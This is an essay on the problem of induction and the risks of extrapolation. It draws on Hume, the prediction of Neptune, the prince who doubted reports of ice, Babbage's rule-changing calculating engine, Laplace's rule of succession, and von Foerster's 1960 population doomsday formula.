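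Epicurus also calls the inferred maker useless as a guide to conduct, because people can learn that virtue tends to bring peace of mind just by watching how lives go. If you hear a piano through the wall at seven every evening, you might infer that the pianist is punctual. But if "punctual" only means that the music has always started at seven, the inference gives you no further reason to expect music tomorrow. A model of growth fitted only to past AI trends can have the same weakness, even when its equations include named causes. If you know that the pianist is a schoolteacher, though, you can use what you know about schoolteachers to predict some silent evenings in August, even if you have never listened in August.

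### The footprint and the unfinished house

In the dialogue, Hume himself raises the obvious objection. If we saw a half-finished building surrounded by bricks, mortar and tools, we would infer that people were building it and expect them to finish. If we saw one human footprint on a beach, we would infer that the person had also left a print with the other foot, which the sea or sand had covered. In both cases we reason from an effect to its cause, and from the cause to something we haven't seen. Hume asks why we can't reason the same way about this life, treating it as an unfinished building.

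His friend answers that we know about people from other experience. We have seen builders finish houses, and we know that people usually have two feet. The shape in the sand, taken alone, would show only that something of that shape had pressed into it. God belongs to no species whose other members we have observed, and we know him only through his work, so we can't say whether he finishes what he starts, or even whether he regards this world as unfinished.

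We may infer more than an effect requires when we have independent knowledge of its possible causes. Suppose a grocer owns only two weights, one of eight ounces and one of sixteen, and uses one at a time. If a hidden weight lifts ten ounces on the grocer's scale, the scale shows only that it weighs more than ten. We can conclude that it weighs sixteen because we know which weights the grocer owns.

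At the end of the dialogue, Hume suggests a more radical doubt, though he says he won't insist on it. He says we can infer a cause from an effect only when we have repeatedly found things of those two kinds together. We can infer fire from smoke this way, but nobody has seen universes produced. If the universe is an effect unlike any other, and God a cause unlike any other, then we can't even infer God from the universe, which Epicurus had allowed his accusers to do.

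Hume's demand that a cause belong to a known species seems too strict as a general rule. Cosmologists study a single universe, yet in 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman reasoned that if it had once been hot and dense, faint radiation should still fill it. Radio astronomers detected that radiation in the 1960s. The early universe was unique as a whole, but it was made of matter and light, and physicists had learned from other cases how those behave when they expand and cool. Hume's demand is more reasonable if familiar parts and processes can satisfy it, even when the cause as a whole is unique. Balguy and Bayes would still have trouble meeting it, because they had no other world-makers to study and no account of how God turns a purpose into a world.

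They did have human minds, and a believer could say that God is enough like a mind for us to predict him. Hume's friend thinks we constantly make the mistake of imagining ourselves in God's place and assuming that he would do what we would do. Bayes and Balguy illustrate the danger, since each credited God with purposes that he himself found reasonable and concluded that God agreed with him about punishment.

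### How an unseen planet was predicted

In a note to the section, Hume states the strictest form of his rule, that if we know a cause only by certain effects, we can never infer new effects from it. He calls the idea that the cause will act in a similar way at another time or place "a very arbitrary supposition". Science seems to break this rule all the time, and the discovery of Neptune is a good test of it.

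By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed too far for astronomers to ignore from the path they had calculated using Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where that planet would have to be. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the place Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune less than one degree away (one degree is about twice the width of the full moon).

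Before that night, astronomers knew of this planet only through its effect on Uranus, yet they had correctly predicted something new, a point of light in a particular part of the sky. They knew from other planets that planets reflect sunlight and move slowly against the stars, just as we know about feet from other people. They had also tested the law of gravity on moons, comets and falling objects. The prediction therefore breaks Hume's strict rule only if we ignore what astronomers knew about planets in general, and his friend's answer about the footprint allows us to use such knowledge.

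Hume's point about the scale still applied to details that the observations of Uranus could not settle. Le Verrier put the new planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, instead of about 30, and gave it roughly twice its real mass. A heavy, distant planet can pull on Uranus much as a lighter, nearer one does, so the observations fixed the planet's direction better than its distance or mass. Both men had also started from Bode's law, a rule about the spacing of the planets. It fitted the planets then known fairly well, but nobody knew why it should hold, and it placed the next planet much too far out.

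Knowing what kind of thing a cause is doesn't guarantee success. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter closer to the sun, perhaps another planet, was causing a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades without finding it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the drift with a new theory of gravity that needed no extra planet. Le Verrier had used the same method and the same kind of cause as before, but this time he failed because Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong so close to the sun.

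Astronomers could discover this mistake because Vulcan, if it existed, had to be somewhere they could look. Bayes and Balguy could check their accounts of God against new facts about this world, which a believer could fairly say contains many separate effects. But the two men disagreed about a sinner alone in a universe and about creatures made perfectly happy without a trial, and no observation they could make would have shown which of them was wrong.

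## The prince who had never seen ice

Writers on religion in Butler's time had a stock example of uniform experience misleading someone. A ruler in a hot country hears that water turns solid in the cold, and refuses to believe it. Unlike the dispute between Bayes and Balguy, this question was easy to settle, because anyone could go to Holland in January and see the frozen canals.

### Three versions of the story

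The English philosopher John Locke told the story in the late seventeenth century. A footnote to an abridgement of Butler's *Analogy* on CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, reproduces his version. A Dutch ambassador tells the King of Siam, now Thailand, that water in Holland sometimes gets so hard in cold weather that people walk on it and it would bear an elephant. The king replies that he has believed the ambassador's strange stories so far, because he took him for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

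Butler cut the story down to one sentence about a prince from a hot country, then turned to his English readers, who reason as the prince does and expect frost only because they have observed different weather. In the Project Gutenberg text of the *Analogy*, he calls frost on any given day next January "supposable", frost on some day of that month probable, and frost at some point in the winter morally certain.

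Hume, in *Of Miracles*, section X of the *Enquiry*, used the story to defend his argument. He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Nobody has ever seen a dead man come back to life, he argued, so all of human experience counts against a report of a resurrection. But the prince's experience of water was just as uniform. If uniform experience justifies us in rejecting the resurrection, it seems to justify the prince in rejecting ice, which is real.

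In the 1750 edition, Hume added an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and said that the prince "reasoned justly". It rightly took very strong testimony to convince him. But Hume also said that the reports, though they did not conform to the prince's experience, were not contrary to it.

Hume explains in a note that an event is contrary to experience if it goes against what has always happened in the same circumstances, but merely fails to conform to experience if the circumstances are new and the result is unlike anything seen before. The people of Sumatra have always seen their rivers flow, so a river freezing there would be a prodigy. They have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. Hume compares this to a new experiment, whose result is always uncertain.

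### Whether the prince reasoned justly

Hume's verdict covers two reactions. The prince might doubt the report and ask for more evidence, or he might be certain that it is false, as Locke's king was. Only the doubt is reasonable by Hume's own note.

Suppose the prince thinks there is one chance in a thousand that water hardens in great cold. He expects any traveller from a cold country to mention ice if it exists, and thinks there is one chance in 50 that a traveller would tell the same story if it doesn't. After one report, he should put the probability of ice at about 5%, so he is right not to believe it yet. A second independent report raises it to about 71%, and a third to about 99%. Reports from three sailors on the same ship wouldn't count as independent, since the sailors could have agreed on the story. If the prince had been certain that ice was impossible, his starting probability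 would have been zero, and no number of reports could have changed his mind.

So Hume's verdict is right about a prince who doubts, but it is less clear whether his distinction protects the argument about miracles. George Campbell, a Scottish minister, objected in a reply that Historical Apologetics reproduces. He argued that we all know how a living body becomes a dead one, and a resurrection only reverses that process. The prince knew of nothing comparable for ice, so if either event deserves to be called contrary to experience, the freezing of water deserves it more. Other early critics, according to the abstract of *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998), complained that Hume's theory would prevent anyone from inferring a novel fact.

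Hume's distinction has a further difficulty that matters more for forecasting. It depends on whether the circumstances are the same, and no two situations are the same in every respect. Moscow differs from Sumatra in its churches as well as its winters, but only the winters affect whether rivers freeze. The prince had seen water stay liquid on hot afternoons and cool nights, and he could fairly have taken this as evidence that temperature was irrelevant too. He had to know something about water already to see that a Russian winter counted as a new experiment.

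### Extending the curve below zero

A prince who measured water's viscosity, or resistance to flow, would have found that it rises as the water cools. Ragueneau, Caupin and Issenmann (2021), in *Shear viscosity and Stokes-Einstein violation in supercooled light and heavy water*, fitted a formula to measurements of water's viscosity. It gives about the values he would have found: 0.80 millipascal-seconds at 30 °C, 1.00 at 20 °C, 1.30 at 10 °C and 1.51 at 5 °C.

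Suppose the prince can't make anything colder than 5 °C and wants to predict the viscosity of colder water. Cooling from 30 to 20 °C multiplied the viscosity by 1.25, and cooling from 20 to 10 °C multiplied it by 1.30. The value at 5 °C closely fits the same pattern. He might guess that the next two 10-degree drops will multiply it by 1.35 and 1.40.

| Temperature | Prince's extension | Liquid water, from the fitted formula |
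|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| −10 °C | 2.46 | 2.63 |

By his reckoning, water at −10 °C is about two and a half times as thick as water at 20 °C, but still much runnier than olive oil. He has no reason, from these numbers, to expect it to bear an elephant.

The prince's extension is also nearly correct for water that hasn't frozen. A small amount of clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, because freezing has to start from a tiny crystal. Ragueneau and colleagues sealed water in glass tubes a fifth of a millimetre wide and calculated its viscosity from how fast very small plastic spheres jittered in it. The prince's figure at −10 °C is only about 7% below their measurement.

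Measurements of colder water don't help much more in predicting freezing. Caupin and Issenmann had found earlier that liquid water at −34 °C is only about 14 times as viscous as at 20 °C. The formula gives an infinite viscosity at about −47 °C, so using that temperature as the freezing point would give an answer 47 degrees too low. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, has a similarly smooth viscosity curve but freezes at nearly 4 °C.

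Water freezes at 0 °C because below that temperature its molecules are more stable in a crystal than in a liquid. The viscosity curve describes only the liquid, so measuring it more precisely would not have shown the prince that a crystal was possible. He could safely have predicted that if water was still liquid at −10 °C, it would be about two and a half times as viscous as at 20 °C, but his measurements gave him hardly any reason to assume that it would still be liquid.

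Extending a curve is different from knowing the conditions under which it holds. The prince could extend his curve from the data alone, but it holds only while the water stays liquid. All his measurements met that condition, so he had no reason to write it down, let alone ask when it would fail.

### What could have warned him

The prince had probably seen other liquids set. Ghee and coconut oil turn solid on a cool night, and molten lead hardens in its mould. Hume thought freezing went against the rules of analogy because it is sudden, whereas we would expect cold to act on water by degrees. But lead also sets at a definite temperature, so a prince who had visited a foundry had a better analogy than Hume allowed. (A real Indian prince might well have seen hail, which would have spoiled the story.)

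These examples should have made the prince less sure, but they wouldn't have told him what to expect in Holland. Ghee sets in a cool room, whereas mercury freezes only at about −39 °C, colder than any ordinary Dutch winter. He couldn't tell from other liquids alone whether water would behave more like ghee or mercury. Even the rule that every liquid freezes if it gets cold enough has an exception, because helium at ordinary pressure stays liquid however cold it gets.

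The ambassador's report was more useful. From it the prince could learn that water freezes, roughly how cold it has to be, and how strong the ice is, without needing any theory. He only had to judge whether the ambassador was honest and in a position to know. Testimony could help him only because other people lived where water freezes, and it could not have helped Butler with death.

A theory of liquids would also have helped. Molecules attract one another, and heat keeps them moving. If the molecules slow down enough, the attraction can lock them into a fixed pattern. Someone who knew this would suspect that the viscosity curve might stop applying at some temperature, even without any report of ice.

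It is much harder to calculate the temperature at which water freezes. Ragueneau and colleagues compare their results with simulations that use the TIP4P/2005 model of water, and the two agree well on how the viscosity of liquid water relates to the movement of its molecules. Yet ice in that model melts more than 20 degrees below the real melting point. A prince with this model would have known that water freezes, but he would have expected the Dutch canals to be open on many days when they were frozen.

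### Norton's material theory of induction

Norton, who rejects any single principle of uniformity, has a general account of why the prince's inference fails while others like it succeed. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two arguments. In the first, some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all do. In the second, some samples of wax melt at a certain temperature, so all do. The arguments have the same form, but the first is strong and the second weak.

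Norton says the difference comes from chemistry. Samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, which justifies the inference about bismuth. No such fact is available for wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. We could try to repair the general rule by restricting it to things that are uniform in the relevant way, but we would need chemistry again to know which things those are. Norton concludes that no universal rule of induction exists. Instead, each inference depends on particular facts and is justified only where they hold.

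The fact that licenses an inference can also have exceptions. Some elements, such as sulphur, form more than one kind of crystal, and these melt at different temperatures. So the fact about elements has to include the word "generally", and the conclusion about bismuth carries some risk. Someone who knows the chemistry knows what kind of exception to look for.

The theory works well on the prince's case. A liquid's viscosity changes smoothly with temperature as long as the liquid remains the same. This fact justifies extending the curve from 5 °C to 1 °C, and to −10 °C in a clean glass tube where the water hasn't frozen, but not to −10 °C on a canal, where it has. The prince used the same numbers and arithmetic throughout, so we can't find the mistake by checking his method. The theory also explains why Hume's appeal to the same circumstances was incomplete, since facts about water determine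 which circumstances matter.

The main objection is that the licensing facts also need support. Chemists believe that samples of an element share their properties because they have examined many samples of many elements, which is another induction. On Norton's view, that induction needs a further licensing fact, perhaps about atoms, which needs support too. This regress either goes on forever or returns to a fact already used, so Hume's problem would arise again for the licensing facts.

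Norton accepts that every licensing fact needs support, but denies that this is fatal. In the 2003 article, he argued that we have to trace real chains of support to see where they lead, rather than assume that they fail. In later work, he compares the facts of science to the stones of an arch. No stone stays up by itself, and it would be silly to ask which one holds up all the others. Chemistry supports some claims in physics, which support some claims in chemistry, and observations bear on both. He thinks such circles are harmless because the facts in them can still conflict with each other or with new observations.

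This is a reasonable description of how scientists work. Metallurgists and physicists who study heat gathered much of their evidence separately, and their results could have disagreed. But the description may not answer Hume, who would ask why facts that have fitted together so far should continue to do so. Beliefs that support one another can also be wrong beyond the range of the evidence. The prince believed that rivers flow, that wells never harden, and that a jar of water left out on the coldest night of the year is still liquid in the morning. These beliefs supported one another, but none rested on an observation of water in a hard frost, such as the one the ambassador was offering him.

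## Babbage's calculating engine that changes its rule

The prince's expectations about water failed in weather he had never experienced, but a regularity can also break when nothing around it changes. Charles Babbage, an English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, described such a case in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837). He asks the reader to imagine sitting in front of one of his engines and watching a wheel that shows a new number every few seconds: 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

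Babbage's engine counts by ones to 100,000,001, but the next number it shows is 100,010,002 instead of 100,000,002. Babbage thought that after seeing a hundred numbers, some people would be satisfied that the engine would go on counting, and that few would doubt it after five hundred. After fifty thousand, he thought, the belief would be almost irresistible.

### The terms around the change

| Position in the series | Number shown | Excess over plain counting |
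|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0 |
| 100,000,001 | 100,000,001 | 0 |
| 100,000,002 | 100,010,002 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,003 | 100,030,003 | 30,000 |
| 100,000,004 | 100,060,004 | 60,000 |
| 100,000,005 | 100,100,005 | 100,000 |

The excesses are 10,000 times the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6 and 10, which are the running totals of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. The engine had always added 1 to get the next number, but now it adds 10,001, then 20,001, then 30,001. This second law holds for 2,761 terms, a third for about 1,430 and a fourth for about 950. At ten turns a minute, a speed Babbage mentions, an observer would wait 19 years for the first change of law and less than five hours for the second.

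The engine's maker adjusted it once, at the start, and nobody touched it afterward. The number 100,010,002 followed from that adjustment as surely as the number 7 did, so counting was only the part of the engine's law that the reader had seen. A version of the passage in *Babbage's Calculating Engines*, a collection first published in 1889, adds the condition that the engine's adjustments stay unaltered. The reader's prediction still fails under that condition, because the original adjustment already produces the change.

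Babbage then imagines a second engine that shows the same numbers, but whose maker has to adjust it before each change. Someone who sees only the wheel can't tell the two engines apart. Before the first change, they couldn't have told either from an engine that never changes its rule.

### Miracles as part of the law

The Earl of Bridgewater left £8,000 for books on the power, wisdom and goodness of God, and the money paid for eight treatises. Babbage wrote a ninth without being invited, partly to answer William Whewell, who had claimed in one of the eight that mathematicians were less likely than other people to make progress on questions about God.

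Babbage thought an engine built to change its own rule showed more skill in its maker than one the maker had to adjust, and he reasoned the same way about God. He argued that people who imagine God repeatedly interfering with his own laws deny him foresight. A greater God would have provided for every change at the creation, including the appearance and extinction of species. On this view, a miracle is "the exact fulfilment of much more extensive laws" than the ones we know, not a breach of law. Babbage compared a miracle to a single cube shown by an engine that has displayed square numbers for thousands of years and then goes back to squares for ever.

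Babbage also uses Butler's caterpillar, but to show that a single law can cover two stages of life that seem to obey different laws. Butler had used it to show that a creature can survive a great change.

The engine shows that a long regularity doesn't make an exception impossible. But Babbage also argued that exceptions are probable, because for every law without interruptions we can construct endless versions with them, so any law we observe is more likely to be one of those. This doesn't follow, because an outcome that can happen in more ways isn't necessarily more likely. A letter can go astray in many ways and arrive in only one, yet most letters arrive. Even if Babbage were right, the interruptions could come anywhere in an endless series, so we would have almost no reason to expect one at any particular point.

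### What a hundred million successes are worth

In 1763 Richard Price published an essay on probability by his late friend Thomas Bayes. In an appendix, Price calculated how strongly someone new to the world should expect the sun to return after seeing it return many times. Calculations of this kind go back to that appendix. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later gave the formula now known as the rule of succession.

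We can derive it from a picture Bayes used, of balls thrown on a table. Someone rolls a ball that is equally likely to stop anywhere along the table, and marks the place without telling you where it is. They then roll more balls in the same way and tell you only whether each one stops short of the mark, which counts as a success. If *n* balls all succeed, the first ball must have gone furthest of the *n* + 1 rolled so far. Each of them was equally likely to go furthest, so the probability of this is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability that *n* + *m* balls all succeed is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next *m* balls succeed, once *n* have:

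(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For the next ball alone, *m* is 1 and the probability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After the engine has counted a hundred million terms, the rule of succession gives about one chance in a hundred million that the next term will break the pattern. The probability that the pattern holds throughout is 99% for the next million terms, about 50% for the next hundred million, and about 9% for the next billion. The probability that it holds for ever is zero, however long the engine has already counted. So even if we accept the rule completely, a long run is strong evidence about the next term but much weaker evidence about a future as long as the past.

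The rule also assumes that the order of outcomes doesn't matter, a property called exchangeability that holds for draws from an urn. So it treats a hundred million successes followed by a failure as being as probable as a failure followed by a hundred million successes. With Babbage's engine, the first sequence is certain and the second is impossible, because the change is built in at a fixed point.

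The second assumption is that all success rates are equally likely beforehand, as all resting places for the first ball were. Counting for ever gets a probability of zero because this assumption gives no special weight to a perfect rate. An observer might instead start by giving a 1% chance to an engine that never stops counting, and spread the other 99% evenly over the possible success rates. After a hundred million terms, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of the engine that never stops. This small change in the starting assumption moves the answer from impossible to almost certain, with the same observations. Because Babbage's engine does eventually change its rule, the observer would also have been more confident in a wrong answer.

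It makes more sense to model Babbage's engine with a change point than with a success rate. Observing a hundred million terms without a change rules out a change in those terms, but our estimate of when it comes after that depends on what else we know. Suppose an observer knows that the maker set one change just after a power of ten, somewhere from a hundred to a trillion, and thinks the eleven possibilities equally likely. By the hundred-millionth term, six of them have passed without a change and five remain. The observer should therefore put the chance of a change in the next few terms at 20%, whereas the rule of succession puts it close to zero.

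Laplace knew that his rule of succession was for people with no other information. After using it to calculate the odds of another sunrise, he added that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Knowing the mechanism makes us more confident of the next sunrise than the rule does, but it can make us less confident of the next number from Babbage's engine. Norton's material theory of induction would lead us to expect this difference, because different facts justify the two inferences.

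Babbage used Laplace's rule in an appendix to answer Hume on miracles. He calculated that seven independent witnesses, each wrong once in a hundred statements, would be enough to outweigh the experience of a million million people dying and staying dead. He added that the odds are two to one that someone who has worked one miracle can work the next one they predict, which is the rule with *n* equal to 1. It is strange to find the rule in this book, because Babbage's own engine is a good example of a case where it doesn't apply.

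### A change that waits for a condition

The working part of Babbage's first engine dated from 1833. He later designed a more powerful one that could change its law either at a set point or when a certain event occurred. For example, it could show square numbers until one ended in 269696, and then switch to cubes. Babbage wrote that this would not happen until the 99,736th calculation. He was wrong, because the square of 25,264 is 638,269,696, so the engine would have switched more than 74,000 terms earlier than he expected.

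The series might also never meet the condition for the change. Babbage points out that no square ends in 7, so an engine set to switch to a second law when a square ends in 7 would show squares for as long as it ran. If an observer altered a digit so that a later number could end in 7, the second law could take over. Until then, someone reading the wheel could not tell this engine from one that could only calculate squares.

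### Grue and the counting rule

In a footnote, Babbage remarks that any law can be interrupted so that it agrees "for any period, with laws of simpler form" and then deviates. More than a century later, Goodman generalized this difficulty with "grue" (green if examined before a certain time, otherwise blue). For any pattern in any finite set of observations, we can describe another that fits them equally well but implies a different next case.

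Babbage's engine causes trouble for the rule of succession even before we ask whether order matters. The first 100,000,001 terms fit both the counting rule and the rule Babbage actually gave the engine. Laplace's formula makes the next number almost certainly 100,000,002 if we apply it to the counting rule, and almost certainly 100,010,002 if we apply it to Babbage's. These probabilities add up to nearly two, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than one. The formula can't determine which pattern should count as success, so we have to decide that before we use it.

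Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" in favor of "green" just because only the definition of "grue" mentions a time, since which definition mentions a time depends on the words we start with. He defined a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before the same time and are blue, or are not examined before it and are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise.

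Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a good history of use in predictions, which he called entrenched. Sensible people do something close to this, but it would have led everyone watching Babbage's engine to predict that it would keep counting. Babbage says that the mechanism for changing the law is "of the simplest kind", so a rule that is awkward to put into words can still be easy to build, and we can't assume that such rules are absent from nature.

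### If any method works

Some philosophers have given up trying to show that induction will succeed, and argue that we should use it anyway. Hans Reichenbach made the best-known case for this in 1938. If the frequency of an event settles down to a fixed value in the long run, someone who keeps predicting the frequency observed so far will eventually get as close to that value as they like. If it never settles down, there is no such value for any method to find. Even trusting a clairvoyant would require induction, because we would judge her by how well her earlier forecasts matched what happened. We therefore have a reason to use induction without evidence that it will work, much as a prisoner who finds a single key has a reason to try it without evidence that it fits.

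Reichenbach's argument is weak because "eventually" sets no limit on how long we might have to wait. Gerhard Schurz has largely repaired this weakness with what he calls meta-induction, in which a forecaster tracks the record of every available prediction method and relies on those that have done best so far. Schurz proved that this forecaster never falls far behind the best available method, even over a limited period and in worlds where fortune-tellers succeed. He then argues that we should use ordinary induction because it has had the best record.

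Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, is inclined to accept the proof but objects to that last step, because people disagree about the record. Billions of people rely on induction almost all the time but make rare exceptions, believing that prophecy or some other unusual source of knowledge has occasionally been right when ordinary expectations were wrong. Schurz can't dismiss their reports by saying that such things don't happen, because that would assume induction is reliable, which he set out to justify. Pitts finds the same kind of reasoning in the Hebrew Bible, whatever the historical truth of the stories. Abraham's wife has borne a son after menopause, as God promised, so Abraham trusts God's next promise against everything he knows about ordinary life. Babbage relies on the same idea when he gives odds of two to one on a second miracle.

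This objection is serious if Schurz hopes to persuade believers, as he says he does. It matters less when both sides can watch the next hundred predictions together and agree on the score. But Pitts also points out that a genuine clairvoyant might die or retire after only a few predictions, so keeping score might never reveal her ability.

Babbage's engine has that second problem without the first. Nobody disputes which numbers the wheel has shown, but before the first change they give no evidence about changes in the rule. At 100,000,001, someone who predicted counting up to that number and the triangular law afterwards has the same score as someone who predicted counting for ever. A meta-inductor has no reason to prefer either forecaster until the next number appears.

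After the change, an attentive observer could infer the new law by induction from four or five terms and then predict correctly for several hours. Schurz's guarantee also holds, but it concerns average success. Someone who kept predicting plain counting through the first thousand terms of the new law would still have been right 99.999% of the time overall. That average would suit a printer of mathematical tables, who can throw away a bad page, much better than a gambler who has staked everything on the 100,000,002nd number.

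## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

Someone watching Babbage's engine could not have told from the numbers when its rule would change, but a 1960 formula for world population had to fail by a known date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, wrote in *Doomsday* that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

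The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own, and left out any that seemed to be copied from another. The formula that fitted best was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. It typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The fitted end date had a margin of error of five and a half years, so nobody could seriously have meant a particular Friday. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

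### Why the formula reaches infinity

Suppose a population of three billion doubles every 30 years. It will reach six billion after 30 years, 12 billion after 60 and 24 billion after 90. This exponential growth soon produces absurd numbers, but they are finite on every date because each doubling takes another 30 years.

If the growth rate also doubles whenever the population does, the first doubling still takes about 30 years, but the next takes 15, and the one after that seven and a half. However many of these intervals we add, the total never exceeds 60 years, so the population doubles infinitely many times within that period. A date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value is called a finite-time singularity.

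The algebra is short. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, the number of people added each year is proportional to its square:

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*

Dividing both sides by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, 1/*C*, every year. It therefore eventually reaches zero, at which point *N* is infinite. Starting from *N*₀ people, this takes *C*/*N*₀ years, which is 60 years if *C* is 180 billion and *N*₀ is three billion. Under exponential growth, 1/*N* keeps halving but never reaches zero.

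The solution, *N* = *C*/(*t*ₛ − *t*), where *t*ₛ is the date of the singularity, is almost the 1960 formula, which has an exponent of 0.99 instead of 1. If the growth rate rises with any positive power of the population, not just in proportion to it, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so the total time for all the doublings is still finite.

Von Foerster and colleagues expected the growth rate to rise because people can talk to each other and cooperate. They suggested that a larger population might therefore form a better coalition against nature. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies competing for food in a milk bottle.

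### Where the curve and the world parted

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations figures from the 2024 revision, in billions. The United Nations figure for 2026 is a projection.

| Year | Formula | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 |

One day before the singularity, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, who would have roughly two square metres of land each.

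For three decades the forecast looked accurate or, if anything, too low. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in *Papers on World Population*. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), notes that the formula predicted population better than most demographers did in the 1970s and 1980s.

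Writers disagree about when the forecast went wrong. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the divergence soon after 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident in the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the population fell below the forecast around 1993. Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the growth rate from the number of people. In the 1960s the population grew by about 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.6%. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. In the 1980s the formula required 2.4%, but the population grew by 1.8%. Because of the earlier faster growth, the population was still above the forecast at that point, and it stayed above until about 1993.

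Anyone who checked only the total population would have kept trusting the formula for more than a decade after growth stopped accelerating, because the total can stay ahead of a forecast for some time after that.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Falling death rates, especially among children, had raised the growth rate in the middle of the century, but they can't keep raising it forever.

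The authors might have anticipated this if they had looked at countries separately. Birth rates in much of Europe had fallen a long way by the 1930s as those countries grew richer, although the postwar baby boom made the pattern harder to see. The paper used world totals to reduce the influence of migration and local fluctuations, which was a sensible way to get a smooth curve but hid the places where the change had already begun. The prince who had never seen ice could likewise have learned about it from colder countries.

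### How seriously they meant it

The paper is plainly playful. It runs the formula backwards to date "Adam" to 200 billion years ago, and it says our great-great-grandchildren won't starve because "they will be squeezed to death". MacEachern points out that von Foerster was a stage magician and suggests in The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) that the absurd conclusion was a trick to draw attention to a serious problem.

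The subtitle is also conditional: population will approach infinity if it grows as it has grown. The authors wanted people to stop it from growing that way. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Today's birth rate is slightly less than half that of 1960, but the population is still growing because people live longer and many are young.

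But parts of the paper go well beyond a warning. The authors concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and said they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. When critics wrote to *Science* to call the work absurd, the authors defended it, according to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026). The title of their 1962 reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", makes the right distinction. A projection is a calculation of what follows if a trend continues, and a forecast adds the claim that it will continue. The 1960 paper is best read as a projection, though its authors sometimes argued as if it were a forecast.

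Other people took it as a forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described the equations as earnest and scholarly. Head Topics reports that in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited the coming population explosion when he or she argued to a Canadian parliamentary committee that farmers needed pesticides.

The best argument in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" for trusting its date was that it lay only 4% beyond the last observation, counting in years since the birth of Christ. But the paper extrapolated population from just under three billion to infinity, which is much further outside the observed range.

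They also claimed that Elizabeth I could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 110 years. This is doubtful, because when Yakovenko fitted a similar formula, which starts out as exponential growth, to population figures up to 1700, it predicted infinite population in the year 3130. He finds that growth became several times faster around 1700 and links this to industry and fossil fuels. If he is right, the 1960 curve describes about three centuries of growth rather than twenty.

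### More people and more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a better account of why growth should speed up. He starts from the fact that inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. Once someone has thought of the plough, every farmer can have one. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast.

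Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that when people can produce more food, they have more surviving children, until income per person falls back to where it started. On one of his estimates of how much land matters to output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to technology's growth rate, which is itself proportional to population, and this gives the equation with *N*² in it.

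His figures roughly support this over the long run. From the year 1 to 1960, the population rose about 18-fold and its growth rate about 36-fold. But from about 1000 BCE to the year 1, the growth rate fell by more than half, from about 0.14% a year, while the population rose from 50 million to 170 million.

Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Europe, Asia and Africa. When Europeans reached these places thousands of years later, Europe, Asia and Africa, together the largest region, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, followed by Australia, while Tasmanians had some of the simplest tools known. Kremer takes this as evidence that larger starting populations made faster progress.

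This is useful evidence, because the regions couldn't copy each other's inventions. But there are very few regions, and a larger land mass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. That could have produced the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

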